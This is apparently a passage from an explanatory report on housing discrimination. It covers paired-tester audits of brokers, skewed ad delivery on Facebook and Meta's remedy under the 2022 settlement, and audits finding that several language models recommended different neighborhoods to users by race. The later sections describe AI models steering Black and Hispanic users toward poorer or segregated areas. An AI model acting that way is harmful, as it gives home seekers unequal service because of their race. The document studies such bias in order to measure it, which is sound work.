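The net differences for 2000 and 2012 are statistically significant, but Oh and Yinger had no data to test the 1989 figure. Steering of Black buyers therefore seems to have grown while cruder forms of discrimination declined. That decline may explain some of the growth, since a broker who turns a client away cannot steer her. For Hispanic buyers, the net differences are mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

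Galster and Godfrey (2005), in *By Words and Deeds*, used the 2000 data to examine several kinds of steering at once. They compared the racial and economic makeup of the areas that brokers offered to each tester, and how much information about areas each tester received. They did this for the homes brokers recommended, the homes they showed and their remarks about places. They also repeated the analysis at three geographic scales, since a broker can keep two clients in the same town but send them to different school districts.

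Paired tests found every type of steering between Black and white buyers. In at least 12 to 15% of cases, brokers volunteered comments that encouraged white buyers to choose whiter, less poor areas. Counting homes would not reveal these comments, and the Black tester would not hear them because the broker made them to the white tester. One agent in the 2012 study told a white tester, "I wouldn't recommend living in South Albuquerque...too many Hispanics."

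Steering had a small overall effect on where people looked, at least by HUD's measure. In 2012, most of the homes that brokers recommended to buyers of any race were in mostly white neighborhoods. Averaged over all tests, the areas that brokers recommended to white buyers were less than two percentage points whiter than those for Black or Asian buyers.

That average comes from large differences that partly cancel. When white testers saw whiter areas than their partners, the gap was about 17 points. When minority testers did, it was 14 or 15 points. In the 2012 tests of Black and white buyers, the white tester saw whiter areas in 25% of pairs and the Black tester did in 17%. Applying the gaps to those shares gives (25% × 17) − (17% × 14.5), or about 1.8 points. So in roughly two pairs out of five, the testers saw noticeably different areas, in one direction or the other. How worrying this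 is depends on how much of the difference was due to chance.

### Schools, crime and pollution

In *Sorting or Steering*, Christensen and Timmins (2018) used the 2012 data to compare neighborhoods on features other than racial makeup. They matched the addresses of nearly 22,000 recommended homes to records on schools, crime, incomes and pollution, then compared the homes recommended to the two testers in each pair, controlling for the features of the advertised home. Like HUD's own team, they found no evidence that brokers were more likely to tell minority buyers that the advertised home was unavailable. They also found no significant difference in the number of homes recommended, but the homes' locations did differ.

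| Feature of the recommended homes' areas | Average for white testers | Difference for Black testers |
|---|---|---|
| White share of households | 69.5% | −4 points |
| Elementary school test scores, relative to the national average | +53 points | −6.2 points |
| Middle school test scores, relative to the national average | +14 points | −7.8 points |
| Recent assaults nearby | 80 | +24 |
| Households with a college graduate | 53% | −3.4 points |
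| Superfund sites (federally listed toxic waste sites) within 5 km | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Toxic air releases, on the federal risk model's scale | 5,100 | +873 |

Some of these gaps are large. The homes that brokers recommended to Black testers had about a third more Superfund sites and assaults nearby than those recommended to their white partners. Asian testers also got homes closer to Superfund sites and toxic releases. Hispanic testers got homes in areas with more poverty and fewer skilled workers. Fine particulate pollution hardly differed, probably because it varies little over the short distances between the homes one broker suggests.

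The school ratings and assault counts are weaker evidence than the rest. Christensen and Timmins collected them from a property website in December 2017, five years after the tests, and found them for only about half of the homes. The school test scores in the table come from a separate source and date from 2012, but cover fewer than half of the homes.

Christensen and Timmins's four-point gap in white households is more than twice the 1.8 points that HUD's team reported for Black buyers from the same tests, because the two teams used different methods. HUD's team averaged the homes in each test and described the areas by census tract. In a third of the searches, every recommended home lay inside a single tract, so the measure could not detect steering in those searches. Christensen and Timmins analyzed each home separately and used block groups, which are smaller than tracts. When they used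 tracts and averages instead, their estimate fell to 2.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from HUD's.

Brokers recommended more homes in Black neighborhoods to Black testers than to their white partners, but they did not recommend more homes in Hispanic or Asian neighborhoods to Hispanic or Asian testers. The steering was mainly away from high-income white neighborhoods. In poorer white neighborhoods, Hispanic and Asian testers got more recommendations than their white partners. Christensen and Timmins conclude that racial makeup can't explain the gaps in pollution. An audit that checked only the racial makeup of the recommended areas would have missed some of these differences.

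The gaps were also wider for minority testers who presented themselves as parents, especially mothers. An audit that tests race and familial status only separately could miss these wider gaps.

Oh and Yinger review three explanations for why a broker would steer a client whose commission he wants: the broker's own prejudice, fear of upsetting prejudiced white customers, and statistical discrimination, which means using race to guess something the broker can't see, such as what a client can afford or where she wants to live. They find some support for all three and the strongest support for the last. In the 2000 data, for example, brokers worked harder for white clients when the advertised home was more expensive, but did not do so for Black clients. They also showed Black clients homes that were cheaper than the one the client had asked about. A broker who reasons this way guesses a client's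 needs from her race, much as the assistant serving the two nurses guesses from the choir line.

### Newsday's hidden cameras

In 2019 Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, published an investigation that used paired tests on a much smaller scale but filmed them with hidden cameras. It recruited 25 New Yorkers to pose as first-time buyers. They carried out 109 tests between April 2016 and August 2017 and recorded 240 hours of footage. Newsday found evidence of unequal treatment in 49% of tests with Black testers, 39% with Hispanic testers and 19% with Asian testers.

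These rates are far higher than HUD's net difference of 8 points, but they aren't directly comparable. Newsday counted many kinds of unequal treatment against minority testers and didn't subtract tests that favored them, so its figures are closer to gross differences. They also cover only one suburban region, while HUD's are national averages.

Unlike HUD's forms, the recordings let anyone check what was said. They also show how polite steering can be. Johnnie Mae Alston, a retired state worker and one of the Black testers, objected to real estate agents deciding where she belonged: "But what about my choices of where I want to live?"

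### Objections, and what changes when the testers are text

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that testers can never be fully matched. A coordinator can give two testers the same income on paper, but not the same manner, accent or confidence. Race can't be assigned at random, so if the white testers happen to be better talkers, researchers will mistake the effect of their charm for discrimination. Such differences could also hide real discrimination. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) raises a similar concern about testers' real education and work experience.

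John Yinger, who worked on HUD's 1989 and 2000 studies, replied the same year that such traits were unlikely to matter much, because selling a home is a fairly simple transaction and brokers ask about few things. Later evidence mostly supports him. The 2000 study recorded some testers' actual incomes and education, and adjusting for these barely changed the results. Christensen and Timmins found some imbalances in the 2012 data, such as Black testers being less likely than their partners to own a home in real life, but still found steering after adjusting for them. The objection is weaker than it was in 1993 but not fully answered, because researchers can't adjust for traits that weren't recorded.

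Another objection is that testers often know what the study is for. Someone who expects a broker to discriminate may act more guardedly or remember the visit less favorably. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) quotes this criticism from the social scientists Douglas Massey and Rebecca Blank and answers that training and strict protocols limit the problem. Using addresses and counts as the main outcomes also helps, because they leave little room for interpretation. Hidden video deals with faulty memory, though it can't stop a tester from behaving differently.

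HUD's researchers told the testers the study's purpose because people who trained in a racially mixed group would have guessed it anyway, and because some testers had needed preparation for what might happen. In the 1989 study, one real estate agent saw a Black tester get out of the car, jumped into his own and drove off.

Critics also object that tests that start from advertised homes miss the homes that brokers don't advertise, and that big-city newspapers carried too few ads from racially mixed neighborhoods. In 2000 the researchers drew extra ads from under-represented communities in four metropolitan areas, and in five they added homes from local papers, housing guides and "for sale" signs. But they left these extra tests out of the national estimates, which therefore still describe only part of the market. The tests also stop after the first meeting, partly because testers can't legally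 put false information in a loan or rental application. Every tester was well qualified, and buyers with weaker finances may face more discrimination.

Replacing human testers with text affects some of these objections more than others. Heckman and Siegelman's objection nearly disappears, because two requests to a housing agent can be identical except for the identity cue, which the auditor can assign at random. Researchers who test landlords by email already do this with names. A cue may still convey more than the auditor intended, as when a name suggests both race and social class.

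Using prompts instead of human testers also removes the risk that testers who know the audit's purpose will act on their expectations. Oh and Yinger point out that a landlord who receives two similar emails in quick succession may realize he is being tested. An auditor of an AI agent can avoid this problem by running each request in a separate session with no shared memory, although a single request could still look artificial.

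Chance variation remains, since a language model can give two different answers to the same prompt. But the auditor can repeat a prompt many times at little cost, so the comparison that required a third human tester can become a routine part of every audit. (How large a difference must be before it counts is a statistical question in its own right.)

The sampling objection applies in full to software too, because whoever writes the requests still has to choose the cities, budgets and wording, and the results may not hold for other choices. One reason not to judge software against HUD's steering rates is that an assistant has far more room to steer than a broker did. A broker whose client asked about one house in Northgate had little room because he tended to suggest others close by, while an assistant may be asked for homes "near good schools" anywhere in a metropolitan area.

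## What did the cases about automated advertising show?

Software helped decide who heard about a home years before anyone could ask a chatbot to find one. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience, such as every adult within 20 miles of Northgate (ad targeting), and the platform then chooses which people in that audience see the ad (ad delivery). In 2019, researchers found that delivery could differ sharply by race even when the targeting was neutral. The federal government took legal action over both targeting and delivery, and in 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system to reduce the differences in delivery. The agreement expired as scheduled in June 2026, and no court had decided whether those differences were illegal.

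### How neutral targeting leads to skewed delivery

Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes her. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to rank the ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

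The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, which usually means clicking. Suppose a landlord bids $10 a click to advertise an apartment in Northgate, and the ad's quality score is 0.05. The system predicts from past behavior that one user has a 2% chance of clicking and another has a 1% chance. The ad is worth 0.25 in the first user's auction and 0.15 in the second's. If the best competing ad is for shoes and is worth 0.20 in both auctions, the first user sees the apartment ad and the second sees the shoe ad.

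The landlord asked for the ad to be shown to everyone, and the formula doesn't use race. But if past behavior differs by race, as it well might in a segregated city, the predictions will differ by race too, and so will the ad's audience.

Prices can also skew delivery. Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them, so a small budget buys a different audience from a large one. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. Delivery would therefore still be somewhat skewed if a platform stopped predicting clicks.

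### The 2019 experiments

HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination on March 28, 2019. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published the first version of their paper within a week. They had spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, using only the tools that Facebook offers any advertiser.

These experiments held the target audience constant and changed the ad, whereas a paired test holds the home constant and changes the home seeker. The ads in each comparison also ran at the same time, with the same budget and bidding strategy, so competition from other advertisers was the same for all of them and couldn't explain why they reached different groups.

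Facebook tells advertisers the sex, age and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The team therefore inferred race from region, using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded the details of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro, so anyone who saw the ad in Raleigh was presumably one of the white voters. The team then ran each housing ad again with the regions reversed, so that they wouldn't mistake a regional difference, such as more interest in cheap houses among people in Charlotte, for a racial one. About 10% of the deliveries went to people outside the chosen regions, whose race the team couldn't infer.

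The housing ads linked to real listings for cheap or luxury homes, to rent or buy. The audience was about 51% Black for cheap houses for sale and about 72% Black for luxury rentals, which a crude stereotype about income would not predict. A generic ad that linked only to Google had an audience much like that of the luxury rentals, so Facebook showed the cheap houses to a whiter audience than it did the generic ad. Ali and colleagues don't claim to know which features of the ads were responsible.

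The researchers learned more about the mechanism from ads that had nothing to do with housing. Halfway through a run, they swapped the pictures in an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad had reversed, although both sexes were clicking as often as before. The researchers also made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square. The transparent pictures chosen to appeal to men still reached an audience that was roughly 60% male, against 45% for those chosen to appeal to women. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

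The audiences for job ads differed even more than those for housing ads. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and over 70% white, while some ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers ran all of these ads themselves, and only a few of each kind, so we can't infer much from the percentages about the average housing or job ad. Ali and colleagues also avoid calling every skew discrimination. One of their ads, for country music albums, reached mostly white users, and few people would object to that.

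Other researchers have since used the same method. Imana and colleagues cite audits of job ads in 2021 and education ads in 2024 that found skews which may violate antidiscrimination law. They also cite a 2022 audit of Special Ad Audiences, a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook had modified the tool to settle a lawsuit, but its audiences remained demographically biased. Race is still hard to measure. Another 2025 audit found that errors in inferring race can make a disparity look smaller than it is. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to reduce skew when demographic data are missing.

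### From HUD's charge to a settlement

The legal dispute began over how advertisers targeted housing ads. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities", and Facebook promised to catch such ads. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups, and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postal code.

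HUD's charge covered delivery as well as targeting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), HUD opened its own complaint in August 2018. After HUD issued the charge, Meta chose to have a federal court decide the case, and the two sides then negotiated for three years. The government filed both its lawsuit and the settlement on June 21, 2022, and the court approved the settlement six days later.

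According to its case summary, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

Because the case settled, it set no precedent on ad delivery. It also left open a defense Facebook had raised in a separate lawsuit. Facebook relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them, and argued that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The 2019 experiments are strong evidence against that claim, because the advertiser made the same choices every time and the audiences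 still differed. It is uncertain whether a court would reject the defense on that basis.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Imana and colleagues describe the system from the settlement and Meta's technical papers. For the landlord's ad in Northgate, it would work as follows:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the landlord's targeting and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. It gives more weight to people who saw more ads, because they have more chances to see this one. Suppose the weighted audience is 30% Black, 50% white, 10% Hispanic and 10% other.
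2. It estimates each person's race. Users report their sex but not their race, so Meta uses a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which calculates probabilities from a person's surname and postal code. Meta assigns people to their most likely group if its probability reaches 50%.
3. As the ad runs, Meta counts impressions (single displays of the ad) for each group. It adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals.
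4. It compares the two distributions. If 15% of impressions have gone to Black users and 65% to white users, with the other groups on target, the differences are 15, 15, 0 and 0 points. The variance is half their sum, or 15%. This is the share of impressions that would have to go to a different group for the distributions to match.
5. It adjusts the landlord's bid. A multiplier raises or lowers the bid for the next user, which changes the ad's chance of winning that auction. The software that chooses the direction receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.

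The last step works only if the numerical summary carries some information about race, because the software chooses which bids to raise based on that summary. The same kind of proxy can also cause the skew that Meta is using it to correct.

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages. The table shows the final targets, which applied from the end of 2023. Each figure is the minimum share of housing ads that had to stay within the limit.

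| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Even when Meta met every target, nearly one in five of the larger housing ads could miss the 10% limit for race.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. In one period from September to December, 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions met the 10% limit for race and 58.8% met the 5% limit, so Meta met both targets by one or two percentage points. Guidehouse also confirmed that Meta met the targets for both sex and race from May to August 2024. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta cited the reviewer's findings and announced that it would extend the system to job and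 credit ads, which the settlement didn't require.

### Does it work?

Guidehouse only recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied after adding noise to them, and it ran no ads of its own. Meta paid Guidehouse's fees, as the settlement required. Imana and colleagues therefore tested the system from outside. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used six ads for things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf and a university, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. They compared 36 pairs, half by race and half by sex.

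The system reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. This result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. Those ads were bound to show fairly low variance when measured against their own average. But a separate estimate, based on how many of the listed voters had matching Facebook accounts, gave almost the same baseline.

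On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, including the group the system should have helped. An advertiser with a fixed budget for housing ads may therefore reach a more balanced audience simply because fewer people hear about the home.

This is avoidable. When the researchers split the same budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by race or sex, so a landlord couldn't do this himself, but Meta could do it for him using its own estimates of users' race and sex.

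Imana and colleagues also criticize the targets. The settlement counts impressions rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad equal weight, however many people see it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have met its target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did.

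The voluntary extension to job and credit ads seems to have achieved less. When the researchers labeled the hair ad as a housing ad, about 43% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55 to 60%, close to the 60 to 65% it reached with no label. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that Meta corrected delivery more firmly where the law required it. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica in 2022 that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been feasible and was a question of will.

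### After the settlement, and a new lawsuit

The settlement expired on June 27, 2026, ending the outside reviews, Meta's obligation to run the system, the court's power to enforce the agreement, and the government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, and Meta does not seem to have said publicly whether it still uses the system for housing ads. Shortly before the settlement expired, Meta's developer documentation, *Ads and Commerce*, still listed restrictions on housing ads, but these concern targeting rather than delivery.

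The federal government is unlikely to press for a replacement soon. HUD now objects when organizations analyze their results by race and then adjust them, which is roughly what the Variance Reduction System does.

The main legal challenge to ad delivery now comes from a private group using local law. On February 11, 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a Washington civil rights organization, sued Meta in District of Columbia Superior Court over access to higher education rather than housing. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public university ads disproportionately to white users. The claims rest on the District's Human Rights Act and its consumer protection law, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

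Judge Yvonne Williams denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the court described the alleged conduct as "archetypal" discrimination. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so the court hasn't found that Meta did what the group alleges. There seems to have been no later ruling as of early December 2026.

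### What carries over to housing agents

Facebook's delivery system divided people by race even though the advertiser had asked to reach everyone. Removing the obvious racial options from the targeting menu didn't solve the problem, because delivery was a separate step that made its own predictions. The line about the first nurse's choir poses the same problem for a housing agent.

Ali and colleagues also found that skew increased when they gave Facebook a larger audience to choose from. Restrictions on targeting push advertisers toward broader audiences and could therefore make delivery matter more. Similarly, a housing agent has more homes to choose from when a user's request is vague.

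The ad audits also show that outsiders can measure unequal outcomes without seeing any code. But those audits relied on Facebook's reports of where each ad had gone, and a housing agent gives outsiders no such report on its users. An auditor who sends paired requests doesn't have to infer anyone's race from location, but learns only how the agent treats invented users. Finding out what its real users receive would take a different kind of audit.

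The comparison with housing agents is limited because people don't ask for the ads they see. Nobody in the North Carolina audience had told Facebook that she wanted a cheap house, so requests couldn't explain why two housing ads reached different groups. But a housing agent answers requests, which differ between users. If Black users more often asked to live near a hospital in Eastfield, they would see more homes there even if the agent ignored race. A check like Meta's, which compares group totals with a baseline, would count that as skew. To separate steering from a faithful answer, an auditor has to hold the request constant.

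Meta's remedy would also work poorly for a housing agent. When an ad has reached too few Black users, Meta can show it to more of them later, and it doesn't matter much which ones. If an agent wrongly sends a Black user to Eastfield, showing Northgate to the next Black user doesn't help the first, who has still missed the homes she asked for. An agent that chose homes by race to balance its totals would also be treating users differently because of race, which steering law forbids.

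## Do language models send different users to different neighborhoods?

Some language models have recommended different areas to users who differed only in race. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) and later work by Samad and colleagues found racial steering when the model itself chose which areas to name. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) found that hints about the renter's identity changed almost nothing, but it tested newer models and gave them a fixed list of real apartments.

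### GPT-4 in ten cities

Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for housing recommendations for people looking to rent or buy in the ten largest majority-minority U.S. cities. They varied characteristics such as the person's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. They compared the racial makeup of the recommended neighborhoods and scored each one on an opportunity index.

The index adds up seven census measures, each expressed in standard deviations from the average: income, rent, home ownership, poverty, unemployment, public assistance and single motherhood. A neighborhood gains a point if its median income is one standard deviation above average, and loses a point if its poverty rate is that far above average.

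GPT-4 tended to send Black and white users to neighborhoods where their own race was the majority, especially in the more segregated cities. It also sent minority users to neighborhoods with lower scores. *ChatGPT Gives Home Buyers Racially Biased Advice, MIT Study Uncovers* (Keenan, 2024) gives the example of a Black woman moving to New York City, for whom GPT-4 suggested mostly Black, lower-income neighborhoods. When a prompt didn't mention race, the answers resembled those for white users, which Liu and colleagues call "default whiteness". An auditor therefore can't treat a user of unstated race as neutral.

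People with housing vouchers also often got recommendations for low-scoring areas, but that result is harder to interpret. High rents raise a neighborhood's score, so a neighborhood scores lower simply for being cheap, and a renter with a voucher may need a cheap one. That explanation doesn't work for race, because an individual's budget can't be inferred from their race.

Keenan reported in May 2024 that the study used 1,152 prompts, but the paper published that October gives a figure of 168,000. The larger number can't come from repeating the same 1,152 prompts equally often, because it isn't a multiple of 1,152. The smaller number also doesn't divide evenly among ten cities. It probably describes an earlier version of the study, and 168,000 is the figure to use for the published results.

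Even 168,000 prompts show only how GPT-4 behaves, and that model is long out of date. Lo also objects that without a list of the homes that were available, nobody can say what a user missed by being sent to one neighborhood rather than another. This objection applies to any open-ended recommendation.

### Seven models and three levels of detail

Real home seekers usually say something about what they want, so Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance added that kind of detail in stages. They tested one model from each of seven companies: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

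Each prompt told the model that it was a real estate agent with experience in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. Its client was a Black, Hispanic or white homebuyer from out of state, or one whose race the prompt left out. The model had to suggest five zip codes. The prompts had three levels of detail:

1. **Race only.** The prompt gave no other information about the buyer.
2. **Race and preferences.** The prompt added one of four descriptions of what the buyer wanted. Some were concrete, such as a single-level house within budget and no more than 30 minutes' drive from downtown. Others were vaguer. A family with two small children wanted a quiet area with good schools and valued "a strong sense of safety and community".
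3. **Race, preferences and inferred priorities.** The prompt also asked the model to infer two to four likely priorities and use them to guide its suggestions. Samad and colleagues wanted to see whether this would reduce steering.

They ran every combination 20 times. Each model gave 320 answers at the first level and 1,280 at each of the other two, which had four sets of preferences. The seven models gave 20,160 answers in total.

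To measure steering, they calculated how often a model recommended each zip code to buyers from one group, then correlated this with the group's share of the zip code's residents. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. For Black buyers, the correlation is 1 if the model always recommended zip codes with a larger Black share more often, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

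The table counts the statistically significant correlations in their results. "Toward" means the model favored areas with more of the buyer's own group, and "away" means it favored areas with less of that group. Each cell covers 28 combinations of model and city.

| Buyer | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 toward, 0 away | 6 toward, 2 away | 5 toward, 0 away |
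| Hispanic | 5 toward, 1 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 1 toward, 4 away |
| White | 6 toward, 0 away | 10 toward, 1 away | 10 toward, 0 away |
| All | 17 toward, 1 away | 17 toward, 8 away | 16 toward, 4 away |

Samad and colleagues conclude that stating preferences often increased the number of models that steered. The number of significant results rises from 18 to 25, then falls to 20. But the number showing steering toward the buyer's own group barely changes. The net increase comes entirely from models that recommended areas with fewer of the buyer's own group.

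The study's design may also explain some of the increase. The second and third levels had four times as many answers as the first, and more data lets weaker correlations reach significance. Ignoring the sign, the weakest significant correlation was 0.37 at the first level and 0.24 at the second. With 84 tests at each level, about four would look significant by chance even if no model steered anyone, and the paper reports no correction for this. Eighteen or more significant results is well above four, but any single one could be due to chance.

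### What the correlations can't show

A more basic problem is that Samad and colleagues calculate each group's correlation separately. The correlation for white buyers describes only what white buyers got, and doesn't compare two people as a paired test does.

Suppose a model gives every buyer the same answers, and these include mostly white Northgate far more often than mostly Black Eastfield. The correlation for white buyers is then positive and looks like steering toward their own group. The correlation for Black buyers is negative and looks like steering away from theirs. Yet the model has treated everyone identically. (It may still be a bad model for Eastfield, whose homes nobody hears about.)

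The results for white buyers are therefore the least persuasive in the table, although they account for most of the "toward" results once the prompts include preferences. The Los Angeles results are better evidence. When the prompts stated only race, GPT-4o's correlations there were 0.60 for Black buyers, 0.58 for Hispanic buyers and 0.69 for white buyers, and Claude's were similar. These two models were almost certainly giving different groups different areas. An area with a larger share of one group usually has smaller shares of the others, so giving everybody the same answers could hardly produce this pattern.

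The measure can also miss steering. Mistral's correlation for Black buyers in Los Angeles was 0.90, the highest in the study, but its p-value implies a sample of only about eight zip codes. The calculation seems to include only zip codes that the model named at least once. If a model named the same five mostly Black zip codes to every Black buyer and the same five mostly white ones to every white buyer, the steering would be total, but there would be no correlation to calculate because it would recommend each of the five equally often. Similarly, Gemini's answers for white buyers in some cities varied too little to give a correlation, so this measure couldn't show whether Gemini was steering there.

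Samad and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing groups directly in Chicago. They mapped the answers given to families who all asked, in the same words, for good schools, parks, safety and community. For Black families, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many with low opportunity scores. For white families, Hispanic families and families of unstated race, they mostly recommended the North Side, where scores were generally higher. This result is the closest to what a paired test would count as steering, though the maps come without a test of how much of the difference was due to chance.

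The wording of the request seems to matter. Buyers who specified a budget and commute mostly got similar areas regardless of race, except in Houston. Unlike a 30-minute drive, "community" has no fixed meaning, so the model has to infer whose community the buyer has in mind.

Houston differed from the other cities in other ways. With only race stated, Claude favored areas with more Black residents for Black buyers. Once the prompt included preferences, no model did, and Llama and Grok leaned toward areas with fewer Black residents. At all three levels, the models that showed a significant pattern for Hispanic buyers favored areas with fewer Hispanic residents. Samad and colleagues suggest that gentrification may have blurred the link between race and place. A simpler explanation may be that the models recommended much the same whiter areas to everyone, in which case these reversals aren't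 steering. When the models had to infer priorities, their recommendations to Black and Hispanic buyers in Houston also leaned toward white areas.

Having the model infer the buyer's priorities first had mixed results as a remedy. Claude's correlation for Black buyers fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago and from 0.42 to 0.36 in Los Angeles, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. Steering of Hispanic buyers disappeared in Chicago, but Gemini's result for Black buyers there became significant. This isn't very surprising, because the instruction tells the model to use its "career experience" to guess what the buyer wants, and well-meaning brokers end up steering by making the same kind of guess.

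Samad and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Zip codes are large and can contain very different neighborhoods. The models had no internet access. The prompts also stated race outright, whereas a housing agent would more often get it from a stored profile.

### Choosing from 120 real apartments

Lo's audit supplied the listings, so the model could not choose where to search. It used 150 invented renters in New York City, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. One wanted a studio for up to $4,150 a month, within 30 minutes of the Financial District by public transit. With each request, the model received 120 real listings and had to pick the best five. Forty of the listings met all the renter's requirements, and the other 80 each failed exactly one.

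Every listing was a single line with an address, borough, zip code, rent, number of bedrooms and commute time. The request came in four versions that were otherwise identical:

- with no name;
- signed with a name that Americans tend to associate with white people, such as Emily;
- signed with a name that they tend to associate with Black people, such as Jamal;
- with no name, but with a sentence saying that the renter had a city housing voucher. New York City law protects voucher holders from discrimination.

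Lo tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Lo ran Luna on all 150 renters with three versions of the task: a plain request, one with an instruction to check every requirement first, and one in which ordinary code had already removed the unsuitable homes. Lo ran Sol and Claude on only the plain version, for 60 of the renters. Each prompt ran three times, and 6,631 of the 6,840 calls gave usable answers.

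A renter with a voucher may be better served by different homes, so a difference in the recommendations isn't necessarily a fault. Lo needed a way to recognize worse service without deciding what each renter ought to like. The solution is a test for listings that are strictly worse than another listing on the same list. A listing is strictly worse if another one costs no more, has no longer a commute and has at least as many bedrooms, and is better on at least one of the three. Three invented one-bedroom apartments show how it works:

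| Apartment | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A, in Northgate | $3,000 | 20 minutes |
| B, in Eastfield | $2,700 | 30 minutes |
| C, in Eastfield | $2,900 | 35 minutes |

A is closer to work and B is cheaper, so neither is strictly worse than the other. C is strictly worse than B because it costs more and is farther from work. If a model recommends A to most renters but B to voucher holders, Lo counts that as lawful adaptation, because the voucher holders get a lower rent in exchange for a longer commute. If it recommends C to voucher holders, it has given them worse service, because nobody should prefer C to B on these criteria.

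This test can't detect steering by itself. A model that sent white renters to A and Black renters to B would pass, since both are reasonable choices. So Lo also compared the neighborhoods of the recommended homes, using seven census measures including income, rent and racial makeup.

By the first test, the models served everyone rather poorly, but almost equally so. On the plain task, 39% of Luna's recommendations were strictly worse than another listing it had seen, compared with 55% for picking at random. The better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper and three and a half minutes closer to work. Adding a white-sounding name changed the share of strictly worse recommendations by 0.3 percentage points, and mentioning a voucher changed it by 0.1.

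Lo made 48 such comparisons, 36 with Luna and 12 with Claude. They covered broken requirements, strictly worse homes, and how far rents and commutes fell short of the best on the list. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant effect was that Claude's picks for voucher holders came $27.60 a month closer to the best available rents. Lo doesn't count this as bias, because it helped the renter and was smaller than the variation between repeat runs.

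None of the 105 neighborhood comparisons across all three models was significant either. For Luna's plain task, the typical recommended neighborhood was 4.7% Black whether renters had white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Claude again came closest to steering with voucher holders, choosing neighborhoods for them that were about two percentage points less white and $5,900 a year poorer than those it chose for renters without a name or voucher. With 105 comparisons, a difference of that size could easily be chance, but it would be worth testing separately.

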